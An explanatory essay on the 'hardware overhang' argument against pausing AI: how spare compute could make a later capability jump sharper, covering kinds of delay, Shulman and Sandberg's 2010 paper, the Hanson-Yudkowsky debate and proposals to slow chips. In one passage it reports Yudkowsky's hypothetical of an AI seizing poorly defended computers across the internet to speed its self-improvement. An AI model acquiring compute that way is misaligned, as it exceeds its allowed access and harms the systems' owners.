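# The hardware overhang argument against delaying AI

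## What a hardware overhang is

A hardware overhang exists when far more computing power is available than an AI system needs at the time its software is first developed. According to the hardware overhang argument against delay, if AI research slows down while computers keep improving, unused computing power accumulates, and a later breakthrough then produces a faster and more dangerous jump in AI capability. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) presents an early version of the argument, summarizing work Sandberg had done with Carl Shulman. The argument came back in 2023 as an objection to pausing the training of larger AI models.

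In steps, it runs as follows:

1. Something delays AI development. It may be a law, an agreement between companies or governments, or simply a missing idea.
2. Computer hardware keeps improving, so the computing power that AI developers could use goes on rising.
3. The delay ends, or somebody finds the missing idea.
4. Developers quickly put the accumulated computing power to use.
5. AI capability jumps, and the jump is more dangerous than gradual progress would have been.
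6. So the delay does harm.

Steps 2 and 4 are claims about chips and engineering that people can check at least roughly. Step 5 is harder to check. The usual argument for it is that a sudden change leaves governments and safety researchers little time to respond. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, gives a more exact condition. In its model, a lab that resumes research after a pause has more compute than when it stopped, so it passes through the remaining levels of capability faster. That speed can add danger if the risk of each advance rises more than proportionally with how fast the lab makes it.

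Step 6 follows from the earlier steps only if the extra danger from a delay outweighs the benefit of what people do with the extra time. The earlier steps don't show this, so someone can accept them all and still want the delay.

### The basic terms

Compute is computing power, measured in operations per second for a machine and in total operations for a training run. Training is the one-off computation that produces a model, and inference is the computation each copy of the model uses as it runs. Training takes far more hardware than inference. A reader's comment on *Cruxes for overhang*, a September 2023 post by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives a rough estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 probably took about 10,000 graphics chips to train and about 8 to run.

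Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers get the same result with less compute. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability; it is fast if it takes months or less, and slow if it takes many years. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI. Spare compute matters most if an intelligence explosion is possible, because the AI systems running on it could then build better systems. But Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for self-improving systems soon becoming far more intelligent than people rests on growth assumptions with too little support.

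### The overhang as a ratio

The size of a hardware overhang is C/R, where C is the compute that developers can give an AI system when its software first works, and R is the compute that one copy needs to run.

Suppose C/R = 1, so one copy of the AI uses all the hardware the developers can get. If it does research about as well as one good scientist, the developers have gained one scientist at enormous cost, and they must double their hardware to get a second. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) describes this kind of case as the alternative to an overhang, in which the first powerful AI is very expensive and so stays rare.

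Now suppose C/R = 1,000, with the same software. The developers can start a thousand copies on the first day, which gives them a thousand artificial scientists to work on the system's successor. Or they can use the surplus computing power for fewer, faster copies or for a bigger version of the system.

The ratio can rise because C grows or because R falls. If better chips multiply C by g while better methods divide R by a, the new ratio is

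(C × g) / (R / a) = (C/R) × g × a.

If hardware doubles ten times, the ratio rises from 1 to 1,024 even with the same algorithms. It rises to 1,000 if hardware improves tenfold and better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of 100.

Nobody knows R before the software exists, so nobody can measure this kind of overhang in advance. A commenter on the forum post *Taboo “compute overhang”* argues that with good enough methods, developers could train human-level AI on very little hardware, so a claim that "enough" hardware exists means nothing until someone specifies the methods.

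C also needs care, because "unused" compute is rarely idle. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that demand is high enough to use all the available AI chips, old and new, and that rents for four-year-old chips are rising. If that demand lasted through a delay, the compute that built up would be serving customers, and developers would have to divert it from them before step 4 could happen.

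The ratio also does not start from 1 today. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, rejects the argument partly because the end of a training run itself frees a great deal of hardware for running copies. The commenter guesses that GPT-4 was trained on 10,000 chips and needs 8 to run each copy, so the training chips could run 1,250 copies. The commenter adds that tripling a model's size multiplies the compute needed for training by nine and the compute needed for running it by three. A model three times as large, trained over the same period, would therefore free 90,000 chips and need 24 per copy, so those chips could run 3,750 copies.

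These are one person's estimates, but if they are even roughly right, developers already get a large overhang without any delay, and the argument has to be about how much a delay adds to it. AI Impacts replied to the comment that it doubted small changes in this mismatch matter much for decisions, and that the low absolute cost of running a model seemed more important.

### What else people mean by "overhang"

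The term has no settled definition. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that when its author asked friends to define it, a plurality said it meant that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post considers that concept useless and advises people to define the term whenever they use it, or to avoid it.

The ratio C/R captures AI Impacts' 2018 definition, in which enough hardware exists to run many copies of the software by the time developers have it. *Computing Overhang*, a wiki page on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, instead defines an overhang as a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. In that case, C stays the same and R drops. This kind of overhang can arise without a delay if the earlier algorithms were inefficient.

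The wiki's example comes from a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became about 43 million times faster at solving a benchmark problem in production planning. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. If those factors simply multiply, switching a 1988 machine to the 2003 algorithms would have immediately made it 43,000 times faster at solving the problem.

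In discussions of pausing, "overhang" more often refers to training. In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts uses it for how much more capable leading labs could quickly make their systems, especially by scaling up training, if they wanted to and the rules let them. This is a training-compute overhang, and it is naturally measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If the largest training run so far used 10^26 operations and a lab could promptly carry out one of 10^28, the overhang is two orders of magnitude. Unlike C/R, which measures how many copies of a finished system could run, a training-compute overhang measures how much bigger the next system could be.

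The term can also describe a gap that remains after the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Its designers will probably have used clumsy methods, and later designs may need far less compute. A commenter on *Taboo “compute overhang”* proposed the name "post-AGI" overhang for the extra intelligence a better design would get from the same compute that built the first AGI. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* includes a similar quantity, the "software efficiency overhang," which is the largest overhang in that model and the one developers use up fastest. Stopping chip production would not remove this gap, because it lies in the software.

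Some writers use the word even more loosely. Second Thoughts applies it to everything that was already in place for AI companies to use before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, including chip factories that could switch products, vast amounts of digital text and office work that people already did on computers.

### Three kinds of delay

"Delay," like "overhang," is ambiguous. A government or company can slow research, limit the size of training runs, or stop the growth of hardware, and the strength of the argument differs in each case.

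The argument fits best when research slows while chips keep improving. C keeps growing while the software stays out of reach, so a lot of hardware is available when the software arrives. Steps 1 and 2 are true by assumption in this case, and a breakthrough can trigger steps 3 and 4 without anyone planning it. A deliberate halt to research works the same way, except that the end of the agreement is the trigger. The best-developed example is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040.

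Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes the deal as pausing software progress from about 2030 while letting compute grow roughly a hundredfold by 2033. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so if the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would be about 5 × 5 = 25 times faster. Forbidden algorithms would also accumulate, because companies in the scenario may research new algorithms but must publish them, and a consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could adopt all the forbidden ones immediately, so R would fall just as C became free.

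*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the same kind of pause with equations. In the model, installed compute grows whatever a lab does, so a lab that pauses its research reaches every later level of capability with more compute than it would otherwise have had. In one worked example, a follower country is six months behind the leader. At the start of a mutual pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch the halted leader. Two years later it would need 5.74 months, although the gap in capability has not changed. The numbers are illustrative, but the example shows steps 2 and 4 operating without any new ideas.

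Developers do not have to use the extra compute to move faster. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a scenario in which compute quadruples in a year and a lab at full speed spends half of its compute on capability research. A lab that starts a year later can follow the same path at the same pace with one eighth of its compute, and in Gan's scenario it spends much of the rest on safety research. Step 4 is therefore partly a claim about what developers will choose to do once nothing restrains them.

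A cap on the size of training runs is another kind of delay, roughly the one a well-known open letter asked for in 2023. Researchers keep improving their methods and factories keep making chips, but no lab may train a model above a set size. This creates a training-compute overhang, so steps 1 and 2 hold too. Steps 3 and 4 are less certain. AI Impacts argues that such a cap leads to rapid progress later if and only if labs escape the cap, either because it ends suddenly or because they evade it, and can then largely catch up to where they would have been.

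A cap could end suddenly if a court struck it down or a government repealed it in alarm at a foreign rival. A cap that rose a little each year would avoid the problem, and the overhang would not matter if the cap lasted and nobody could evade it. Suppose the cap limited training runs to 10^26 operations and labs could afford 10^28 when it ended. They might train the larger model straight away and lose nothing by having waited, or they might resume their old rate of growth from 10^26 and remain behind by as long as the cap had lasted. AI Impacts expects a result somewhere in between, partly because a run of 10^28 operations goes better for a lab that did one of 10^27 the year before.

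If research and chip production both halt, step 2 of the argument fails, because C stays flat and no additional compute accumulates during the delay. Existing chips would remain, as would any overhang they had already created. Forethought leans toward a similar policy of banning the construction of new chip factories and computing capacity while letting capability rise slowly through better software. R would then fall while C stayed constant. Developers would use the savings as they came, leaving less unused compute for a sudden jump in capability.

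Actual proposals often mix these types. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a limit on the total compute companies use for internal research, backed by a cap on individual training runs. The limit slows algorithmic progress, and the cap restricts the size of models. Neither stops chip manufacturing. A moratorium on data centers, which the post describes as unattractive by itself, would restrict hardware directly.

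Whether a given delay creates an overhang can also depend on the definition. AI Impacts says in *Cruxes for overhang* that slowing the spread of ideas between labs clearly creates none. That is reasonable if the overhang is in training compute, since no rule holds back the size of training runs. But the same delay could create an overhang under AI Impacts' own 2018 definition, because if chips keep improving while ideas spread slowly, more hardware will be available by the time the software is developed.

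## How the argument was first made, 2008 to 2010

The overhang argument grew out of an older forecast of when human-level AI would arrive, based on trends in computer hardware. Critics replied that better hardware does not by itself produce the software. In 2010 Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, asked what would happen if the critics were right and the software came late. Their answer applies to AI that is delayed because it is hard to build, and extending it to AI delayed by a government ban requires several further assumptions.

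### The hardware argument and its critics

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, attribute the older forecast to the roboticist Hans Moravec, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. They summarize it as an argument with two premises. The first is that hardware will keep improving exponentially, so that processing power greater than the human brain's becomes cheap within several decades. The second is that researchers will then probably develop the software for human-level AI, and then for superhuman AI, within another two decades. The conclusion is that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

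*Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg's blog post on the paper, gives a looser version of the argument. In this version, Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a chip about every two years, leads to cheap human-level processors by about 2040. Human-level AI follows within 30 years, and an intelligence explosion happens by 2070. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) makes a similar case for superhuman AI by about 2033, based on estimates of the brain's processing power and of how soon computers will match it.

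Sandberg found the premise about chips "pretty plausible." He also thought it moderately plausible that human-level AI would set off an intelligence explosion, since people could copy a skilled AI and run it fast. Critics usually attack the step from chips to human-level AI. He cites the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher David Chalmers for the objection that people could have an extremely powerful computer and still not know how to run an AI on it.

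Vinge had already allowed for some of this in his 1993 essay *The coming technological singularity*. He wrote that it was probably foolish to expect human-level AI before hardware matched the brain, except in the far-fetched case of an AI that thought very slowly. He also expected the software to be tricky and to involve many false starts. On that view, the hardware comes first and keeps improving while researchers struggle with the software.

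If the critics are right, human-level AI will arrive later, but chips will keep improving at the same rate. If available computing power doubles every two years, C/R rises from 1 to 1,024 during a 20-year wait for the software and to nearly 33,000 during a 30-year wait. So even the forecast's supporters, who allowed 20 or 30 years for the software, left room for a large overhang, and critics who expect the software to take longer should expect a larger one.

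### Yudkowsky's "Hard Takeoff"

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that a single project would outpace the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts, with guest contributions from Shulman and the economist James Miller.

In the post "Hard Takeoff," Yudkowsky claimed that hardware had "run so far ahead of AI theory" that people owned incredibly fast computers they didn't know how to use for thinking. Getting AI right could therefore produce a huge, sudden jolt. He noted that a processor of the time went through two billion cycles a second, 20 million times the rate of a neuron, which fires about 100 times a second at best. The brain makes up for its slow neurons by using a great many of them at once. Yudkowsky suspected that most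 of this parallel activity was only a workaround, and that a well-designed computer cluster of moderate size could think much faster than a person while using less total computing power than the brain.

That is a guess about how brains work, and the factor of 20 million does little to support it, because a processor cycle and a neuron firing do different amounts of work. If the guess is right, though, comparisons of total computing power are misleading, because an overhang in thinking speed could exist well before computers match the brain's total power.

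Yudkowsky also described "resource bonanzas". In his example, an AI running on a thousand processors improves itself so slowly that the changes it has already planned will take 50 years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or its owners rent a much bigger cluster. Yudkowsky supposed that 10,000 times more computing power might speed up its progress only tenfold, which would still cut the 50 years to five. Every later improvement to the code would also run on 10,000 times more hardware, so it would have a larger effect. He compared this to piling up uranium until a chain reaction sustains itself.

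In this example the extra compute belongs to other people, so C, the compute available to the AI, can rise suddenly even if nobody has delayed anything and the developers were already using every processor they had. The AI has to be good enough to benefit from the extra compute. Yudkowsky said he would not fear Cyc, a long-running project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, even on a machine the size of the Moon.

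In 2008, Yudkowsky thought the surplus of hardware already existed. If he was right, hurrying could no longer prevent an overhang, although a delay could make it bigger. He was not arguing about delay himself. He declined to predict the speed of a takeoff in numbers because he expected too many sudden jumps and bottlenecks.

### Brain emulation and the order of technologies

Much of the 2008 debate was about brain emulation, scanning a brain in great detail and running a model of it on a computer. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book, explains that this requires scanning technology, a way to turn scans into a working model, and enough hardware to run it. The guide adds that the order in which these technologies arrive affects how much warning people get.

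The order also determines whether there is an overhang. If hardware comes last, the first emulation will strain the largest computers available. If scanning or modelling comes last, computers may by then be able to run thousands of copies of the first working emulation.

Hanson's post "Emulations Go Foom" describes the development of emulations in terms of cost, without saying which technology will come last. Once an attempt with a 1 percent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups try, and most fail within a decade. The groups expect the first emulations to be very expensive. After one group succeeds, it quickly finds ways to make its emulation several orders of magnitude more efficient, and then further savings become hard to find. The group starts selling emulations when their cost falls well below the wages in some profession.

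The easy savings Hanson expected would create a hardware surplus soon after the breakthrough, even though an emulation that works but costs too much to sell suggests that hardware is the last obstacle. This surplus would be much like the "post-AGI" overhang, and reaching the breakthrough sooner would not avoid it. Hanson doubted that any single project would benefit enough from it to take over the world, since he expected information to leak and the leader to be little more than a year ahead.

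Miller's guest post describes the hardware-limited case more plainly. A group with $300 million would rent computers at off-peak times instead of buying them, which might give it $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours. Its emulation might still need ten seconds to do one second of human thinking. Everyone would expect the cost to fall as chips improved, so they would know years in advance that emulations would transform the economy.

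Shulman's post "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" comes closest to the reasoning of 2010. He starts at the point where running an emulated engineer costs less than hiring a human one. From then on, the project's progress depends on how much hardware it has, because it no longer needs to find experts. His model has three quantities. The project's knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years spent on improving emulations. Its hardware is h, and each unit of hardware runs e emulated researchers, where e depends on s because better knowledge makes emulations more efficient. Knowledge then grows at the rate

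ds/dt = h × e(s).

With 1,000 units of hardware and one researcher per unit, a project does 1,000 researcher-years of work in a year. With 100,000 units it does the same work in less than four days. Shulman imagined such a jump happening if a government gave the project a large share of a country's server farms.

He concluded that with little hardware, diminishing returns may cancel out each gain, while with a lot of hardware each gain leads to more gains, causing an intelligence explosion. The equation supports only part of this. Because h multiplies everything on the right-hand side, ten times more hardware lets the project reach any given level of knowledge in a tenth of the time. But the project still follows the same path, so if improvements run out at some level of knowledge, more hardware only gets it there sooner. In this model, spare hardware can speed up an explosion but can't cause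 one that would not otherwise have happened.

### The 2010 paper, step by step

Shulman and Sandberg presented their paper at a conference on computing and philosophy in Munich in October 2010. A sizeable part of the talk dealt with whether better hardware makes AI perform better. Sandberg wrote in a post that the link was real but weak in many fields. Hardware had helped with chess, text processing, computer vision and the use of larger datasets, and had helped indirectly by drawing more clever people into computer science. Better software had often produced bigger improvements. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without "an equally radical intelligence improvement."

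A billionfold improvement in hardware over 40 years is about 30 doublings, or one every 16 months. The contrast with AI's disappointing progress is striking, but it doesn't rule out hardware as the main obstacle. Nobody has a unit for comparing gains in intelligence with gains in hardware, and someone who agreed with Vinge would have expected modest results for as long as computers remained weaker than brains.

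The evidence is also dated. Since 2010, developers have made AI much more capable in large part by training bigger models with more compute, and participants in the recent debate over capping training runs assume that more compute produces better systems. Today's AI therefore looks more limited by hardware than the AI Shulman and Sandberg were studying.

They inferred from the weak link that AI faced a serial bottleneck, meaning that some of the work has to happen in sequence, so extra people can't speed it up. New algorithms depend on rare insights, and researchers have to design experiments, run them and wait for the results before going on. Sandberg's example is that 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working on the same problem for ten, although both groups put in 10,000 years of work. If he is right, progress in AI should be slow, intermittent and perhaps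 unpredictable.

Sandberg then assumes that once human-level AI exists, its effective intelligence is proportional to the amount of fast hardware its owners give it, whether they use that hardware to speed it up, make it cleverer or run more copies. The speed of an intelligence explosion therefore depends on how much spare hardware they have, which depends on what had been holding AI back.

If hardware is the obstacle, researchers build the first human-level AI as soon as they can barely afford to run it, on something like a future version of Google's servers, so C/R is close to 1. They have to wait for more hardware before they can run many more copies, so an intelligence explosion at first grows only about as fast as Moore's law allows.

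If software is the obstacle, hardware passes the necessary level years before researchers find the missing ideas, and it keeps improving while they search. Once they find those ideas, they can immediately run many copies of the AI, or fast ones, which makes a sharp intelligence explosion possible. Salamon (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute, likewise argued that if AI is limited by software, there may be enough hardware to run it at far more than human speed by the time the software exists.

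Sandberg concludes that people who are optimistic about software should expect human-level AI early, followed by a fairly gradual intelligence explosion, while pessimists should expect it late, followed by a very sharp one. He finds it hard to argue coherently for a transition that is both late and smooth.

Many supporters of the original hardware argument end up on the pessimists' side of this divide. They expected AI to arrive 20 or 30 years after cheap processors matched the brain. A large laboratory could have bought that much computing power long before it became cheap, so by the time AI arrived, the laboratory could run a great many copies of it.

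### A tension in the reasoning

The serial bottleneck that explains why the software comes late should also slow research after it arrives. If 10,000 human researchers can't finish in one year what 1,000 could do in ten, then 10,000 artificial researchers of the same ability can't either. Shulman's 2008 equation doesn't account for this, because it adds up researcher-years and so counts 10,000 researchers working for one year the same as 1,000 working for ten.

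The best reply is that spare hardware can make AIs think faster. A thousand AI researchers who think ten times faster than people can each do ten years of sequential thinking in one year. According to the summary in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky made a similar point against Hanson in the 2008 debate, arguing that having a hundred times as many people is nowhere near as useful as having a hundred times as many years. So the overhang is much more dangerous if extra chips can speed up each AI than if they can only run more AIs.

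Speed helps less with experiments, which still take time however quickly the researchers think. Sandberg himself has listed seven possible limits on how fast intelligence could amplify itself, including available hardware, software complexity, investment and the gathering of empirical information. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an article from the technology think tank IEET, quotes the list to argue that none of these limits rules out an intelligence explosion. Even if it's right, a large stock of spare chips removes only the hardware limit.

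### Could AI come late and still arrive smoothly?

The claim that a late transition will be sharp depends on hardware improving on schedule. If chip progress stalled before computers were powerful enough for AI, the lack of hardware would delay AI, and there would be little spare computing power when it arrived. Sandberg thought the schedule was plausible, though the optimism of the chip industry's latest forecasts amazed him.

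AI might also need far more computing power than people assume. The reading group's guide mentions the physicist Richard Jones, who argues that emulating a brain would require simulating it molecule by molecule, and that this is infeasible. If he is right about the molecules but emulation is eventually possible, it would arrive very late and use all the hardware anyone could afford.

Miller's guest post contains a more general difficulty. He treats hardware and software as substitutes, so the better one is, the less developers need of the other. Developers with plenty of hardware can then build AI sooner, using cruder software. The first working version will probably be wasteful and use most of their hardware. R then rises with C, and the first AI leaves little hardware to spare even if it comes late. Developers might still find ways to make it much more efficient soon afterwards, as in Hanson's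 scenario.

How much this weakens the paper's conclusion depends on what is missing. If it is an insight that no amount of computing can replace, hardware piles up as Shulman and Sandberg describe. Yudkowsky assumed that such cases exist when he made his remark about Cyc. If researchers can replace most of the missing insight with larger models and more trial and error, they will use new hardware as it becomes available, and AI will improve in smaller steps. Hanson's view fits this second case better. He argued that most powerful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community, rather than on a few key ideas.

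A late, smooth transition is easier to defend than Sandberg suggests. His conclusion holds if hardware keeps improving, AI needs no more of it than expected, and hardware can't replace the missing ideas.

### Late because it is hard, or late because it is banned

Shulman and Sandberg argue that if decades of effort go by without human-level AI while computers keep improving, that is evidence that missing ideas were the obstacle and that a lot of spare hardware has built up. A delay caused by a ban would not be evidence of how difficult AI is. Sandberg's post discusses policy, including measures to slow chips down, but not a legal delay to AI research.

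Part of the reasoning still applies, because improving hardware adds to the surplus regardless of what is delaying the software. The table assumes that computing power doubles every two years, that the amount needed to run one copy stays the same, and that the ban does not slow improvements in chips.

| What delays human-level AI after the hardware is good enough | Years of delay | C/R when it arrives |
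|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| A ban | 4 | 4 |
| A missing idea | 20 | 1,024 |
| A missing idea, then a ban | 24 | 4,096 |

A ban can thus create an overhang even if AI is hardware-limited, where the 2010 paper predicts none, because it keeps a working method off the computers that could run it. But the overhang is small unless the ban is long. If AI is software-limited, which is the paper's most alarming case, a ban of a few years changes relatively little. It still multiplies the ratio by four, but the ratio was already 1,024 and the transition was likely to be sharp anyway.

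The paper supports an argument against delay only if one also assumes that the ban leaves chip progress mostly unaffected. Shulman and Sandberg could assume that chip progress would continue because their scenario has no ban or other interference. A ban might slow chip progress even if it doesn't cover chips, because companies that can't build larger AI systems might buy fewer chips.

The argument also depends on the software being ready, or nearly ready, when the ban ends. In the 2010 scenario, researchers have spent the whole period working, and only the last piece is missing. But if a four-year ban stops research when AI is five years of research away, AI will still be about five years away when the ban ends. The extra hardware may shorten that time, as it does in Gan's model of a pause. If Shulman and Sandberg are right about the serial bottleneck, though, it won't do so by much, and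 people will see intermediate systems before the final one. A cap on training runs is closer to the 2010 scenario, because the ideas can be ready when the cap ends.

People would also have more warning under a ban. Sandberg expected a late breakthrough to surprise almost everyone because it would follow a long period of disappointing results, and he thought a sharp transition dangerous partly because of that surprise. A ban is public, and governments would presumably impose it because they already believed that powerful AI was close. They could still be surprised if a rival broke the ban in secret.

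The paper also does not show that hurrying would help. Its early transition is gentle because the software turns out to be easy, and spending more on research does not make the software easier. If AI is hardware-limited, developers are already building it about as soon as they can afford to. If it is software-limited, hiring more researchers brings the breakthrough forward only a little because of the serial bottleneck.

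## What early strategists concluded about delay

Few early writers used the hardware overhang as an argument against slowing AI. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), who were building AGI themselves, made the clearest case for hurrying. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, they advised starting serious work soon, because better computers would later let developers move faster than anyone could think through the ethics. But they did not argue that hardware accumulating during a ban would make the ban dangerous. Other writers who worried about spare hardware wanted to slow chip development, speed up brain emulation or put safety research first.

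### Sandberg's options

Sandberg ended *Why early singularities are softer* by asking what to do if AI seemed likely to arrive late and suddenly. He expected such a transition to leave little time to make AI docile and to give a large advantage to whoever built it first, which would tempt developers to compromise on safety.

One option was to prepare for a software breakthrough. If AI mostly stagnated but occasionally made a significant advance, that would suggest that software was the obstacle and that surplus hardware was building up. Researchers who recognized the risk, and incentives to limit arms races and the spread of the technology, could then be in place before the breakthrough. Sandberg thought this would be very hard to arrange because, almost by definition, most groups would not see the breakthrough coming and so would have little reason to maintain expensive protections. He also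 mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law, but asked who would want to do that.

He also considered removing the software obstacles right away, so that AI would arrive while hardware was still scarce. This is the closest he came to saying that people should hurry. He presumed that removing the obstacles was very hard, since somebody would already have done it if it were easy.

Sandberg's other suggestion was to hasten brain emulation, in the hope that hardware would be the last thing it needed. People could start immediately by working harder on brain scanning and the relevant neuroscience. But if the neuroscience took longest, emulations would also arrive late, with plenty of spare hardware to run on. Emulation research might also reveal enough about thinking to lead to AI. Sandberg considered that a relatively good result, because the AI would come early, when hardware was still the constraint.

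Preparing institutions would help people cope with a large hardware surplus. Sandberg's other options are ways to reduce C/R, the number of copies that developers could run when the software first works. These options partly conflict, because slowing Moore's law could delay brain emulation, which needs a lot of computing power and which Sandberg hoped to bring forward. He did not discuss slowing AI research, and in his scenario there would be little reason to, because a lack of ideas is already holding the research back.

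### Goertzel and Pitt's case for starting early

Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt worked on OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. They doubted anyone could guarantee that an AGI would act for human benefit, so they proposed nine ways to improve the odds. The ninth was to develop advanced AGI "sooner not later."

They wanted AI to progress slowly enough for researchers to revise their designs and ethical theories after each advance. But computers, programming languages and algorithms keep improving, so developers can turn the same idea into a working system faster each decade. In 2012, practical work on AGI was so slow that they saw no danger of it outpacing ethical theory. They therefore wanted more of the work done while the tools were still slow. Otherwise, groups with little concern for ethics might later use abundant computing power to rush ahead by brute force.

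Suppose that testing an idea took 32 days of computing in 2012 and that computing power doubled every two years. By 2022 the same test would take one day. Researchers who started in 2012 would have a month to think about each result before the next one came in, while those who started in 2022 would have a day.

This argument is about how fast developers move before they have AGI, whereas C/R measures how many copies they can run once they have it. Goertzel and Pitt did consider that an AGI improving its own algorithms might also acquire more hardware, and that the two kinds of improvement would reinforce each other. They proposed building AGI with a strong motivation to consult people and other AI systems as it modified itself, even if that slowed its improvement.

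The strategists also favored an early start because they hoped that people with very different views could use internet tools to work out shared values, which would then help set the goals of the first AGIs. Both the tools and AGI would have to develop quickly compared with hardware. They admitted this would be difficult, since hardware is easier to improve in small steps and attracts far more money. This hope is also a weaker reason to hurry AGI than to hurry the tools, which are no help if AGI arrives first.

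Whether an early start helps depends on what ethical and safety research needs most. Suppose AGI is 20 years away at the current level of effort and 12 years away if effort increases. Hurrying gives safety researchers eight fewer years, but lets them study more advanced systems sooner. This is worthwhile only if they would learn more from working with those systems than from having the extra time. Goertzel and Pitt expected ethical theory and AGI to develop together, so they thought hurrying was worthwhile.

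Early work also helps other developers. OpenCog's ideas were public, so anyone, including the careless groups that worried Goertzel and Pitt, could later use them on much faster machines. They acknowledged that terrorists or other malicious people might copy an open-source AGI project, but they trusted open development more than development by a secretive elite.

Their advice to speed up AGI also depended on the assumption that AGI was moving so slowly at the time that ethical theory could easily keep pace. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing faster than safety research can't rely on that assumption, so the early argument offers only limited support for later versions, such as the one Sam Altman of OpenAI put forward in 2023.

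### Their separate objection to bans

Goertzel and Pitt also argued that governments were very unlikely to ban AGI, and that a ban would probably fail. They imagined an "AGI Sputnik moment," an achievement that convinced the public and policymakers that useful human-level AGI was near. Some countries might then ban the research, but others would press on for the economic benefits while diplomats were still negotiating. Countries can detect one another's nuclear tests from a distance, but secret AI research would be much harder to detect. Goertzel and Pitt made an exception for the case where progress stalled badly after the Sputnik moment, which might leave time to set up a system of treaties.

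An earlier ban would have to separate work on AGI from ordinary AI, which was already useful in search engines, financial trading and military logistics. A dozen AGI experts had tried at a workshop to devise tests for such distinctions, but they reached no definitive answer. Goertzel and Pitt concluded that no rule was clear enough for a government to enforce.

Goertzel and Pitt thought an unsuccessful ban on AGI could be much riskier than no ban. It would slow AGI somewhat but also move the work to "rogue nations," where developers might care less about ethics. They did not make an overhang argument, though one would have fit here, since the added delay would give those developers better hardware. The harm they described comes from who builds the first AGI, and it would be just as great if chips stopped improving.

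They weren't against slow progress either. They discussed an "AGI Nanny," an AI at least as intelligent as humans, with the power to police the world and prevent people from building more advanced AI too soon. It would give up control once people understood AGI and its ethics well enough. They saw no reason in principle why this couldn't work, but they didn't know how such a system could come to power ethically or what would happen if it misbehaved. A rival team might also use the same code to build a self-improving AGI first. They thought starting early was a more practical way to keep progress slow.

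### Slowing chips instead

Gwern Branwen's essay *Slowing Moore's Law* (about 2012, later updated) examines the opposite policy, slowing hardware progress. It argues that brain emulation depends heavily on computing power, while AGI built from scratch depends more on ideas. Slower chips would therefore make AGI more likely to come before emulation, and slower software research would make that less likely. Gwern cites estimates that emulation would need between 10^18 and 10^43 operations per second. On the trend at the time, supercomputers would reach the lower figure by 2019 and the higher one by 2111.

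Slower chips would also reduce the hardware surplus that worried Sandberg, while delaying the brain emulations he wanted to hasten.

Gwern doubts that terrorists could stop chip progress, but he thinks that a coalition of governments could. When he wrote, fewer than 14 companies made most of the world's chips. Twenty manufacturers could make chips with features 130 nanometers wide, an older scale, but only five could make them at about 20 nanometers. The cost of a chip factory had risen from about $1.5 billion in 1998 to $5 billion in 2010. These factories use so much power and purified water that a country would struggle to hide one. They are also easy to disrupt. In December 2010, a voltage drop lasting less than a tenth of a second cut one Toshiba plant's production for the quarter by 20 percent, and world production of the type of memory it made by 7.5 percent.

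Gwern also looks at what happened to hard drives after floods in Thailand in 2011 hit factories that made about a quarter of the world's supply. Progress did not catch up after the factories reopened, and even slowed down, although one might have expected prices to fall unusually fast because research presumably continued during the shutdown. Gwern had predicted that prices would fall only at their old rate, so that a dollar would buy about 79 gigabytes by August 2014, but it bought 33.

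This counts against the idea that progress always recovers after an interruption, but it is only one case, and the floods may not be the main cause. Mergers had also left only three hard-drive manufacturers, which may have weakened competition. Unlike the floods, a government halt to AI research would leave chip factories running, so developers would not have to wait for anyone to rebuild them.

Gwern does not say that governments should slow progress in chips. He writes that justifying this would take a very solid argument, "a case I cannot make nor will make here." He points out that more expensive processors would hurt developing countries and that slower economic growth causes deaths. He also credits an earlier writer, Berglas, with informally proposing such restrictions between 2009 and 2012.

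### Safety before capability

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued in their 2012 chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* that designing the first AI may take a great deal of research, but making more only requires copying the software. The number of AIs could therefore grow until they filled the available hardware, and there might soon be more of them than people.

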